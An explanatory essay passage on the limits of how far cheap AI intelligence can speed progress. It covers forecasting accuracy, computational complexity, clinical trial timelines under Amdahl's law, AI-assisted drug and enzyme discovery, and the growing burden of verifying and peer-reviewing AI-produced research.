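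Some of the questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters are shown the market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had clearly beaten that price, once he allowed for the number of tests. Copying the price would therefore have done about as well as the best human or AI forecasters.

Bots took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, in September. Metaculus forecasters had earlier given this result a 15 per cent chance. However, the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the contest covered only about four months.

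Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has therefore held so far, but it has only just become testable. AI matched people this year, and two close seasons cannot show whether it has reached a ceiling or is about to pass them. Alexander puts the chance that it will go far beyond them at about 70 per cent. The best evidence he discusses for a ceiling is a 2010 study, co-authored by Daniel Reeves, in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 per cent for sports results and 6 per cent for film takings. Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately keep their matches uncertain. On Metaculus questions, which are mostly about world affairs, the Pros improve on always guessing 50 per cent by 0.13 Brier points, compared with about 0.04 for the markets in the sports study.

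Yet Alexander also expects the gains to be limited. In Astral Codex Ten, he made three rough estimates of how good the best possible forecaster could be, using comparisons such as machines' lead over humans in chess. If a market gave a 50 per cent chance to something that later happened, this forecaster would on average have given it 54, 56 or 62 per cent, depending on the estimate. That difference could make a trader rich over hundreds of bets, but it might hardly affect a minister's decision about whether to prepare for one war.

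Cheap forecasts may matter more than slightly better ones. Superforecasters can charge over $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times, while one AI company offers an answer in ten minutes for a few dollars. A forecaster who works with another such company writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI still has worse judgement than people but makes up for it by researching more thoroughly, for example by reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

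These results come from short-term questions with clear answers. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that experts still think AI is worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how adopting a policy would change the crime rate. Those questions matter most to anyone choosing a policy. Both human and AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI. In the summer they gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem this year, and it solved one in September.

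### Problems that take too much computing

A reasoner can have all the relevant facts and still be unable to finish the calculation. Suppose a planner has 100 yes-or-no decisions to make and a long list of conditions to meet. Each condition gives an answer for each of three decisions, and the planner must choose at least one of those answers. Computer scientists call this problem 3-SAT. There are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of decisions, or about 10³⁰, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. As with chaos, even a much faster machine would help only a little. One that was a thousand times faster could handle only ten more decisions in the same time, because 2¹⁰ is about a thousand.

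A better method can gain far more, and experts have been wrong about how good a method could be. Most believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that in the worst case the time needed for 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of decisions. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* (2026) reports that OpenAI disproved it in October with a method whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially. Such a method can still be too slow to use. For example, 2^√n also grows more slowly than an exponential, but with 10,000 decisions it again comes to 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

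Other limits are now theorems. The permanent of a square table of numbers is a sum much like the determinant that students learn to calculate, but without the minus signs. In November OpenAI and Anthropic independently proved Valiant's conjecture (VP ≠ VNP). It follows that no general method can calculate permanents with a number of additions and multiplications that stays below some fixed power of the table's size, so no AI, however able, will find one. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) also describes OpenAI's proof that, even with the best possible method, the work of multiplying two very large n-by-n tables grows as n^2.25. Doubling n then takes about 4.8 times the work, compared with eight times for the school method.

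The most important question of this kind, P versus NP, is whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. It is still open, though according to RMF24's *AI i P kontra NP. Stawką bezpieczeństwo szyfrowania na świecie* (2026), most computer scientists expect the answer to be no. If they are right, no method will quickly find the best solution to every large routing problem.

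People can often do without the best solution. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) gives the example of a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route 855,597 units long. By June, researchers had shown that no route could be more than 69 units shorter, a difference of less than 0.01 per cent. A driver could have used Helsgaun's route from March 2003, but proving that it was the shortest took until May 2004 and the equivalent of 85 years on one computer.

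### Changing the question

The same is true of many forecasts, because people usually want them for some other purpose. A city can protect itself from flooding without knowing when a storm will come, by building a barrier against the highest flood it is likely to face. Or suppose an engineer has to keep a chaotic machine on course for 30 days, and its errors double every day. To predict its position on the last day, she would need measurements about a billion times finer than the error she can tolerate. If she can measure and correct the machine daily, her measurements need to be only twice as fine. Cheap intelligence could help her design the controls, but only for something she can push, and nobody can yet do that to a hurricane.

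Intelligence therefore reaches a firm limit on some questions when no easier question can take their place. Examples are which of two theories is true when all the evidence fits both, when a particular atom will decay, what the weather will be on a given day next year, and what the exact permanent of a very large table is. Other problems only seem to have such a limit, because people have used a poor model, failed to record what they know, or asked for a prediction when a precaution would do. Curing a disease has no known firm limit, but much of the evidence it requires does not exist yet and has to come from experiments.

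## How much do experiments and clinical trials slow things down?

A new drug can take up to 15 years and $2.6 billion to develop (Bilodeau 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). Much of that time is spent on testing, first in cells and animals and then in people. Cheap intelligence shortens the design work far more than the testing, so on its own it makes a single drug arrive only a little sooner. It could help much more by increasing the number of drugs that work. The main dispute is over how long the trials have to take.

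### Amdahl's law

Some steps can't begin until others have finished. Amodei calls this serial dependence when researchers need one discovery to get the tools for another. It also happens within a single project. A company can't choose the dose for a large trial until it has learned from a small one which doses are safe, and hiring more people wouldn't remove the wait.

Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out what they gain by speeding up only part of a sequence. If p is the share of the original time that goes on the steps they can speed up, and s is how many times faster those steps become, then

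speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a drug takes 12 years, with four years of design and eight of trials, and AI makes the design work 100 times faster. Then p is 1/3 and s is 100, so the speed-up is about 1.5. Design now takes two weeks, the trials still take eight years, and the whole programme takes 8.04 years. Making the design instant would save only those last two weeks. Shorter trials would save far more:

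| Design | Trials | Whole programme | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 8 years | 12 years | 1 |
| 10 times faster | 8 years | 8.4 years | 1.4 |
| 100 times faster | 8 years | 8.04 years | 1.5 |
| 100 times faster | 4 years | 4.04 years | 3 |
| 100 times faster | 1 year | 1.04 years | 11.5 |

Real savings in design time have been smaller than a factor of 100. The best-known case is rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the target in the body and to design the molecule. Heffernan, in *AI is finding drugs faster*, reports that this took about 18 months, and that Insilico puts the traditional time at two and a half to four years. The drug's final trial began recruiting in September 2026 and should produce its main results in October 2029, so it should take about twice as long as the design work did.

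### More drugs or faster drugs

Better design can still raise the share of drugs that succeed. Ruxandra Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), distinguishes this success rate from trial speed. About 12 per cent of drug candidates now win approval, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*. If AI doubled that, 100 candidates would yield about 24 approved drugs instead of 12, but each would spend as long in trials as before.

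When each attempt at treating a disease has to build on the last, a higher success rate shortens the wait for a treatment even if trials take as long as before. If each attempt has a one in ten chance of success, researchers will need ten attempts on average. With a one in two chance, they will need two. At five years an attempt, the average wait falls from 50 years to ten. The saving is smaller if companies can make several attempts at the same time.

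Early results suggest that AI is improving drugs' odds of success in clinical trials. Drugs usually go through three phases of trials. Phase 1 tests safety and dose in a few dozen people, Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase 3 compares it with the alternative in hundreds or thousands of patients. Heffernan cites an analysis of 129 drugs developed with AI, in which 77.8 per cent succeeded in Phase 1. The usual rate is about 70 per cent, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. For Phase 2, PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports success rates of 45 per cent for biotechnology companies built around AI and 29 per cent for the whole industry.

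Teslo puts the average success rate in Phase 3 at 57.8 per cent. Multiplying the usual rates for the three phases gives about 12 successes for every 100 drugs that enter trials. Using the higher AI rates for Phases 1 and 2, with no improvement in Phase 3, gives about 20. This is a rough estimate, because the rates come from different groups of drugs and the Phase 2 figure for AI is based on limited data. Bilodeau also warns that the advantage in Phase 1 may not last into later trials.

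Individual results are mixed. In a trial of 71 patients, those who took the highest daily dose of rentosertib gained an average of 98 ml of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20 ml. That is encouraging, but the trial was small and mainly tested safety. A drug that Verge Genomics identified with AI for the nerve disease ALS failed to get beyond an early trial. Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, said that his company had about 50 AI companies search its data on 10,000 compounds and that none produced a working drug (Rawat, *Drugmaker CEOs Say AI Alone Can't Cure Diseases*). Rawat also cites a McKinsey consultant's estimate that about a quarter of mid- and late-stage failures come from unintended effects elsewhere in the body, which current AI models struggle to predict.

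Whether US regulators have approved an AI-designed drug depends on how "AI-designed" is defined. In September 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved lirafugratinib, a treatment for a rare bile duct cancer, which Relay Therapeutics discovered by combining laboratory experiments and machine learning. The tracker AIAIAI.FYI still reported in November that no AI-discovered drug had full approval, and noted that nobody has agreed how much of the work AI must do for a drug to count. Its leading candidate was zasocitinib, whose discoverers also relied heavily on physics simulations. The FDA should decide on zasocitinib in early 2027.

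### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei expects powerful AI to deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. He estimates that major discoveries, which come about once a year and are usually new ways to measure or alter living things, drive more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks these discoveries depend mostly on talent, because the same few researchers often make several of them, sometimes with little money. Many could also have come earlier. For example, scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

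Amodei believes that most such discoveries do not depend on one another, so many AI biologists could pursue hundreds at once. But each discovery still requires some rounds of experiments, which take time. He is therefore open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Both would be a hundredfold speed-up, but ten years leaves room for several rounds of experiments, including ones that fail.

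He has since made bolder claims. In the video Anthropic showed to investors in November 2026, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Can AI cure cancer?* In the 2024 essay, the five to ten years began only once powerful AI existed, whereas in the video he seems to be counting from the present. Yet in July he had told the medical news site STAT that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress each year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*.

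Dave Ricks, chief executive of the drugmaker Eli Lilly, replied to the video that "randomized human proof is the long pole in the tent", as Kalinic reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'*. He meant that the slowest part is showing that a drug works in people by comparing randomly chosen groups.

### Why trials are slow

Amodei blames much of the delay on weak drugs. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge trial to tell whether it does more good than harm. Trials of drugs that work very well can be much faster. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. He thinks his forecast is compatible with a delay of about one year per drug, from start to finish.

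In the transcript Dwarkesh Patel published of his later interview with Amodei, Patel supposes a similar figure, trials that last one year. Teslo attributes that figure to Amodei, who says only that trials will go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast".

Teslo's main objection is that a drug can be very likely to succeed and still need a long trial. The example is osteoporosis, which weakens the bones, mostly in women after menopause. Researchers can reproduce it unusually well in rats by removing the animals' ovaries, so they have a good idea which drugs will work in people. As a result, 83.7 per cent of Phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed. But few patients break a bone in any given year, so each trial typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion. Investors have largely given up on the disease, and only two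 drugs remain in late-stage development.

This is strong evidence that a high success rate does not make trials short. It is weaker evidence against Amodei, because a drug can be almost certain to work a little better than the alternative without being anywhere near a cure. The size of a trial depends on how big the improvement is. Let a be the share of untreated patients who break a bone during the trial and b the share of treated patients who do. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, each group needs roughly

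7.85 × (a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)) / (a − b)² people

Suppose 6 per cent of untreated patients break a bone within three years. A drug that prevents a quarter of these fractures lowers the figure to 4.5 per cent, and a three-year trial would need about 7,000 people to detect the difference. If a drug prevents nine in ten fractures, a one-year trial of about 1,050 people could show that it works. In that year, about 2 per cent of untreated patients and 0.2 per cent of treated patients would break a bone.

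A reader who replied to Teslo at Asimov Press applied this reasoning to an extreme case, arguing that if a drug for a chronic disease made every patient perfectly healthy within months, nobody would need 15 years of studies to see that it worked.

Safety is harder to prove quickly than effectiveness, even for a drug that works well. If none of n patients suffers a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. In the one-year trial above, about 525 people would take the drug, so researchers could miss a side effect that affects one patient in 200. Ruling out one that affects one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 treated patients. If a side effect takes five years to appear, researchers must follow patients for at least that long to detect it.

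Drugs that delay ageing are harder still to test, because their effects take decades to show. Even Amodei notes that scientists might double the human lifespan within his five to ten years without yet being able to know it.

Teslo also points out that small early trials, besides confirming what a drug does, show how a disease behaves in people. AI needs that information to design better drugs. Most current systems learn mainly from data on animals and on cells in dishes, which are imperfect guides to the human body. Better models therefore require more human trials, and the cycle of running trials and improving models can go no faster than the trials.

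### Measuring something sooner

Researchers can shorten a trial by measuring something that changes before the patient's health does. Doctors call this measure a surrogate endpoint. In an osteoporosis trial, for example, researchers could measure bone density instead of waiting for fractures.

Surrogates also affect which diseases companies work on. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research which found that the FDA accepted short-term surrogates in about 92 per cent of approvals for blood cancers but only about half of those for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112 per cent more private research money. The study estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner would raise research investment by 7 to 23 per cent. Teslo expects that if AI improved drugs but trials stayed slow, money would flow to diseases with quick results, such as cancer, and away from ageing. Lirafugratinib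 fits that pattern, as the FDA approved it after a trial of 116 patients with no comparison group, in which 46 per cent responded to the drug.

AI can search old trials for promising surrogates, but someone must first show that changing the surrogate changes the patient's health. It took 12 years to qualify bone density as a surrogate for fractures. Teslo blames scattered data, a slow and opaque official procedure, and a lack of funding for work that every company could then use for free.

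Judging a drug only by a blood measurement can be a serious mistake. Novartis's drug pelacarsen lowers lipoprotein(a), a particle that carries cholesterol in the blood and is linked to heart disease. In September 2026 the company announced that the drug had not reduced the risk of a major heart attack or stroke in a late-stage trial. A trial that measured only lipoprotein(a) levels would have made the drug look like a success.

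Rules also delay the start of trials. In the United States, a company that wants to give a new drug to people for the first time typically needs clearance from both the FDA and an ethics board. Under Australia's Clinical Trial Notification scheme, an ethics committee with scientific expertise reviews most early trials, and the company only has to notify the national regulator, which can still inspect or stop a trial. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that Australian sites start giving drugs to patients about twice as fast. A faster start would let researchers learn from early trials sooner, but it would not shorten a five-year study of fractures.

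Amodei also wants faster approvals, and fears that the approval pipeline "will get jammed up" when AI produces many more drugs.

### Simulated trials and automated laboratories

Better simulation could reduce the number of trials people need to run. BioinvestGPT, a company in Copenhagen, uses DNA data to model virtual patients who match the entry rules of a real trial, then tests a model of the drug on them. KSL reports that the company shared forecasts for several prominent trials before the results came out, and that five of the first six were right. For example, the company correctly predicted that a Novartis drug for a rare muscular disease would bring no significant benefit.

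The simulation predicted five of the six trial results correctly, but six forecasts are too few to show much. Someone tossing a coin for each trial would get at least five right about 11 per cent of the time. The one mistake was predicting that pelacarsen would succeed. If nobody yet knows whether lowering a substance in the blood prevents heart attacks, the people building a simulation have to assume an answer. Simulations may be more useful for deciding which trials to run, in an industry that spends about $140 billion a year on testing drugs in people.

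Laboratory work before the trials is easier to speed up. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes how Claude designed binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs must. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports that laboratory tests confirmed that Claude had designed working binders, though the results were weak against a synthetic protein called BBF-14.

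Machines from the company Carterra measured how well the designs worked, testing many at once without supervision. According to SelectScience's *Carterra enables Anthropic's autonomous AI Protein Design Study*, the machines needed as little as 1 per cent of the material that older equipment uses. For one target, Claude's best design bound about 11 times more tightly than the winner of an earlier design competition. The machines also tested the human, mouse and monkey versions of a target together, which made a follow-up study unnecessary. This is Carterra's own account of its product, but it shows how automation can allow steps that used to be done one after another to be done at the same time.

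AI can also redesign a slow procedure. Anthropic announced in November that Claude had helped shorten the purification of a protein particle from about three days to 90 minutes, according to 金融界's *Vertex执行董事长称AI在5至10年内治愈大多数人类疾病是胡说，尚无完全由AI设计药物获批上市* (2026). In Amdahl's terms, this moves a step from the fixed part of the work to the part that intelligence can speed up. This is the best kind of evidence for Amodei's view that intelligence can be used to get around slow experiments, though it concerns one procedure, not a whole research programme.

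Some people expect robots to take over the rest. An article in Semafor predicts that humanoid robots will handle mice and slice tissue, so that every laboratory can run day and night. A laboratory that now works 40 hours a week would then have about four times as many working hours. That would help where staff time is the limit, but it would not make cells grow faster. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Yuval Elani, who works on biochemical technologies at Imperial College London, says "we aren't really close" to robots that can do the fiddly, one-off tasks a good student does almost by instinct.

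### The enzyme find

The discovery behind that controversy shows how much faster a computer search can be than laboratory work. In September 2026 Anthropic asked about 950 Claude agents to search a DNA database for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents searched more than 200,000 sequences in 21 hours, picked out 3,500 and narrowed them to the 20 most promising. Anthropic estimates that such an analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

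One agent noticed evenly spaced repeats in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria, next to the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, so it might lead to a new way of editing genes. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

The company's scientists then tested it in the laboratory and confirmed that the repeats produce short pieces of RNA, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System*. But in early October they still did not know what the system does or whether it can edit genes. Gustavo Sudre, who studies AI and the brain at King's College London, told CNN that most of the work lies in getting from an "interesting pattern" to "useful knowledge".

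Another team may already have done some of that work. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a recent doctoral graduate of the University of Copenhagen, described Anthropic's result as "essentially the same finding" as his team's unpublished research. According to Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı*, the team had studied the system for four years, and Mestre had shared drafts and analyses with Claude during that time. He did not accuse Anthropic of taking the work deliberately. He thought the model had possibly learned from his material, but it was more likely that people had guided the search more than the company's phrase "autonomous discovery" implied.

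Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists could not read those conversations, and that it knew of no published description of ART. It also accepted that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme, as NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports, and claimed only to have discovered the repeats beside it. If Mestre is right about the human guidance, the 21-hour figure excludes expert work that made the search succeed. Scientists still have to work out ART's function by experiment, whoever found it first.

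## Who can check so much new knowledge?

An experiment can check an idea, but most new results also need someone to read them, look for mistakes and decide whether to rely on them. Cheap intelligence produces more results but doesn't give people more time to read them. This hardly matters when a computer or a patient reader can check a result in minutes, but some results take years to check, and journals are already running out of reviewers.

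### From counterexamples to policies

Finding an answer can be much harder than checking it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 may take dozens of tries, but checking that 83 and 97 work takes one multiplication. The gap was far larger for the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao calculates that about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant had to be zero, while each of the map's three formulas has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Brute-force search was therefore very unlikely to find the counterexample, yet anyone who knows some algebra can confirm it quickly.

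Sometimes an answer is easier to produce than to check. Writing that a pesticide does not harm bees takes seconds, but testing whether that is true takes years. The table starts with the results that are usually easiest to check.

| Kind of result | How to check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample | Do the calculation | Very little |
| Machine-checked proof | Run the checking program and read the statement it proves | A statement that differs from the one people meant |
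| Software with tests | Run the tests | Situations nobody tested |
| Empirical claim | Repeat the analysis and, if possible, the experiment | Bad data, luck, different conditions elsewhere |
| Policy | Adopt it and wait | What would have happened without it |

For a machine-checked proof, a person or an AI writes out every step in a formal language, and a program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. Ramos and colleagues checked the Jacobian map with the program Isabelle, and other people published checks in another program, Lean, on the same day, so a bug in one program would probably not have misled everyone. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, and some of the amateur proofs on Left to Solve went wrong at this step.

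Software tests leave more room for error. If a program passes 3,000 tests chosen at random from the situations it will meet, its failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, by the same rule as for a drug's side effects. Many scientists do not test their software carefully. In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2016 study that found spreadsheet errors in one in five genetics papers, some of them because Excel had turned gene names such as SEPT2 (Septin 2) into dates.

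Empirical claims are even harder to check, partly because researchers often don't share their data. In another study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, researchers had promised in 1,800 biomedical papers to share their data and code, but 93 per cent did not. Without the data and code, readers could not repeat the calculations.

### A model in which checking is scarce

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, built an economic model around this difference in costs. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result is

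c = w × t / S

Here w is the price of an expert's time, t is how long it takes to learn the truth, and S is the expert's experience. Waiting counts as a cost even if the expert does little in the meantime, because someone has to answer for the result before the truth is known. Experience lowers the cost because an experienced expert can often predict the outcome.

Suppose w is $100 an hour and S is 10. If a mistake in one task takes an hour to show up, verifying that task costs $10. If a mistake in another takes a year, or 8,760 hours, verification costs $87,600. A firm that will spend at most $1,000 on verification can verify only the first task. Ten times as much computing power would make both tasks ten times cheaper to automate, but would not change the cost of verifying either.

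As computing power grows without limit, AI becomes cheaper than people at every task in the model. But firms can never both automate and verify a larger share of tasks than people can afford to verify. This follows almost directly from the assumptions, since computing power lowers the cost of automating tasks but not the cost of verifying them. Firms may automate the remaining tasks anyway, because they keep the savings while other people bear much of the harm. Catalini and colleagues compare this to the drug thalidomide, which chemists could make before biologists could verify its long-term side effects.

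They also expect the supply of good checkers to shrink, because people gain experience from the routine work that AI takes over. In the simplest version of the model, an expert's experience settles at the hours of practice per year divided by the share of experience lost per year. With 1,000 hours and a 5 per cent loss, it settles at 20,000 hours. If AI took over four-fifths of the practice, it would settle at 4,000 hours, and each check would cost five times as much at the same wage. Practice in simulations could make up the difference.

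### Can AI do the checking?

All this assumes that people do the checking. Catalini and colleagues also consider handing it to AI, which would make verification cheaper as computing power grows. But they add a penalty for mistakes that the AI worker and the AI checker share, and they assume this penalty is large rather than estimating it from data.

Adding checkers can help much less when they share mistakes. Suppose a checker misses one error in ten. If a second checker's misses were unrelated, the pair would miss only one in 100. But if half of each checker's misses came from a shared blind spot, the pair would miss slightly more than five in 100, and adding more checkers with the same blind spot would never bring the figure below five. Human reviewers who learned from the same textbooks have this problem too, so any discount applied to AI checking should depend on how much worse the problem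 is for AI. Nobody in this debate has measured that.

The assumption fails for formal proofs, because the program that checks them is not a language model and so doesn't share a language model's mistakes. Catalini and colleagues accept this, and count mathematical proofs and protein folding among the cases where verification is easy. AI has also caught human errors in theoretical physics, where several of Astra's answers turned out to be right and the experts' solutions wrong.

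Peer review, in which other specialists judge a paper before a journal publishes it, gives less encouraging evidence. The editors of *Organization Science*, a management journal, ran its submissions and reviews through a program that detects AI writing. According to WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals* (2026), more than 30 per cent of the reviews used some AI, and these were harder to read and focused less on data. But the reviewers used AI however they liked, some perhaps to save time, so the findings are weak evidence about what a good model could do if an editor told it to look for errors.

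An AI checker would save less than the formula suggests on questions that take a long time to test. In the model, halving an expert's fee halves the cost of verification, but an osteoporosis trial still has to wait for patients to break bones. Verification would remain a bottleneck for such questions even if AI read all the results.

### What journals and archives have done

The load is easiest to see at arXiv, a free online archive where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions doubled in eight years, then nearly doubled again in two. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, more than one for every five papers.

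The archive tightened its rules three times in 2026. Since January, first-time contributors have needed an endorsement from an established author in their field, according to Library Learning Space (2026). In May the archive announced a one-year ban for people who post AI output that they clearly never checked. 404 Media gives the example of a paper that still contains an AI's instruction to fill in a table with real numbers. In October the archive limited each person to two submissions a month, as a stopgap while it improves its moderation. telescoper (2026) notes that the limit applies only to whoever submits the paper, so members of a large team can take turns submitting.

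Submissions still reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was about 4 per cent more than in September, but October has an extra day, so the daily rate rose by only about 1 per cent. The limit may have slowed the growth, though one month is too short to tell.

Some of the errors are crude, such as references to works that do not exist. A study by Zhenyue Zhao and others, described in *Ban for Authors Submitting AI Content 'Welcome but Unenforceable'*, found nearly 150,000 of these references in papers posted to four preprint archives in 2025. A computer can catch most of them by looking each one up. Wrong assumptions in the analysis take a specialist far longer to find, and nobody has a comparable count of them.

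Journals are under similar pressure. Submissions to *Organization Science* have risen 42 per cent since late 2022 while the quality of the writing has declined, and the editors attribute nearly all of both changes to AI. EdexLive's *AI use in scientific submissions to major academic journal up by 42%* quotes their conclusion that the system is moving towards "more rather than better research". The editors reject most of the extra papers, many before review, but someone still has to read enough of each paper to make that decision.

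Other journals have begun turning papers away unread. Turner (2026), in *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers*, quotes a letter in which a journal declined to consider his team's paper because its reviewers could not keep up. He had reviewed 13 manuscripts for a single journal in six months. Reviewers are mostly people who also write papers, so reviewing can keep up only if they review more as they submit more. If each paper needs two reviews, a team that submits one paper a year needs to do two reviews, rising to six if AI lets it submit three papers.

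*AI Content Peer Review Strained as 100+ Publishers Act* (Blake, 2026) reports that in November more than 100 university presses in 26 countries signed a charter that commits them to rigorous peer review and to keeping human judgement central. They will need more reviewers to keep that promise, but finding people willing to review a paper already takes months, according to Blekhman in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*.

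### The production-progress paradox

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that publishing more papers brings faster progress. The number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, doubling about every 13 years. Yet by the measures they collected, progress stayed constant or slowed. They call this the production-progress paradox.

Scientific progress is hard to measure. One study counted a paper as disruptive if later papers cited it without also citing the work it was based on. The share of disruptive papers fell steadily, but their number stayed roughly constant because more papers were published. However, citation habits have changed, and AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein structures, was not disruptive by this measure. Another analysis looked at the discoveries behind each year's Nobel Prizes. In 1970, 90 per cent of them were less than 20 years old, compared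 with 50 per cent in 2015. This could mean that great discoveries have become rarer, or only that the prize committees now take longer to recognise them.

Scientists who compared Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s rated the early ones about as important as the later ones. Economists found that it takes ever more researchers to keep improving computer chips, crop yields and life expectancy at the same pace. These findings are good evidence that progress per paper and per researcher has fallen. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that it is less clear whether total progress has slowed.

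Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that overproduction of papers is partly to blame for the slowdown in scientific progress. If a researcher can read 200 papers a year and her field publishes 2,000, she sees a tenth of them. If it publishes 20,000, she sees a hundredth, and she is likely to choose those that are already famous, so a new idea has less chance of being noticed. Producing more papers then does little good, because the limit is how much researchers can read. Others usually explain the slowdown by saying that researchers made the easy discoveries first. Narayanan and Kapoor think this accounts for at most part of it, because new fields keep opening up, but their measures can't separate the two causes. If discoveries are getting harder, science needs cheap intelligence.

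A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that these critics of AI leaders were writing about AI like that of July 2025, whereas the leaders had been predicting something far more capable. The objection now looks stronger in mathematics, where AI has since settled famous old questions as well as adding papers. But better AI doesn't give researchers more time to read, so even excellent papers will compete for their attention unless AI does some of the reading too.

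### True but not understood

If AI did the reading as well, people could end up knowing that many things are true without knowing why. This briefly happened with the Jacobian counterexample. Tao wrote that the formula, presented on its own, looks like a "massive miracle". Anyone could confirm that it worked, but the formula didn't explain why such a map should exist.

His post, dated the day after the announcement, gives a geometric explanation that mathematicians had already begun to work out. It considers a map that multiplies a linear expression by a quadratic one. The map can produce the cubic (z − 1)(z − 2)(z − 3) in three ways, because any of the three factors could be the linear expression. Three different inputs therefore give the same output, as in the counterexample, and nobody can recover the input from the output alone. But if the linear expression's root differs from both roots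 of the quadratic, nearby inputs give different outputs. The map can be undone near any such input but not as a whole, which is the combination that the conjecture ruled out.

Tao still had to show that the inputs could form an ordinary three-dimensional space. He proved by calculation that one particular slice of them does, but said he had no completely satisfactory geometric reason why. Using a different approach, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen explained in *Jacobian Conjecture* which combinations of variables appear in the formula, but called the numbers in front of them an open problem. Tao's construction produces those numbers as well, apart from trivial changes of variable.

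A mathematician needs the explanation, not just the formula, to know how to try the same idea on other kinds of multiplication. Narayanan and Kapoor give an example of what can happen to a field without good explanations. As a graduate student, the mathematician William Thurston proved many of the main theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. His proofs were hard to follow, and few prominent theorems were left for others to get credit for, so people abandoned the subject even though interesting questions remained. AI could lead people to abandon many fields at once in the same way.

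### Acting on results nobody understands

Institutions often act on knowledge they can't explain. Doctors could see that aspirin relieved pain, so they prescribed it for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it did so. Catalini and colleagues argue more generally that people don't need to understand how an AI reached a result to use it safely, provided they can verify the result itself.

This works as long as people use the result under conditions similar to those in which they checked it. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the planets' positions very accurately by adding small circles to their orbits. Their method was good enough for making a calendar, but it would not have helped send a spacecraft to Mars. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a modern equivalent, an AI model that learned from 10 million orbits to predict planetary motion very well without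 learning the law of gravity.

Policies often have to work under new conditions. Suppose an AI recommends a tax reform for reasons that no official can follow. The finance ministry could try the reform in one region first, and people could check part of the AI's reasoning against the results. A government could not test a peace treaty this way. It would have to rely on the AI's record in other cases without knowing whether they were similar enough, and ministers would have to defend the decision to the people it affected without being able to explain it.

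But AI can also explain results and look for mistakes in them. Tao used a chatbot to discuss the counterexample and confirm several of his calculations. Narayanan and Kapoor mention two projects, Black Spatula and YesNoError, that use AI to find flaws in research papers. They have also developed tests of whether AI agents can reproduce published results.

An AI can help find errors even before anyone trusts it. If it flags ten suspected mistakes in a paper and only two are real, a reviewer who spends five minutes checking each one will find those two in under an hour. But if it reports no mistakes, she can't confirm that without reading the whole paper.

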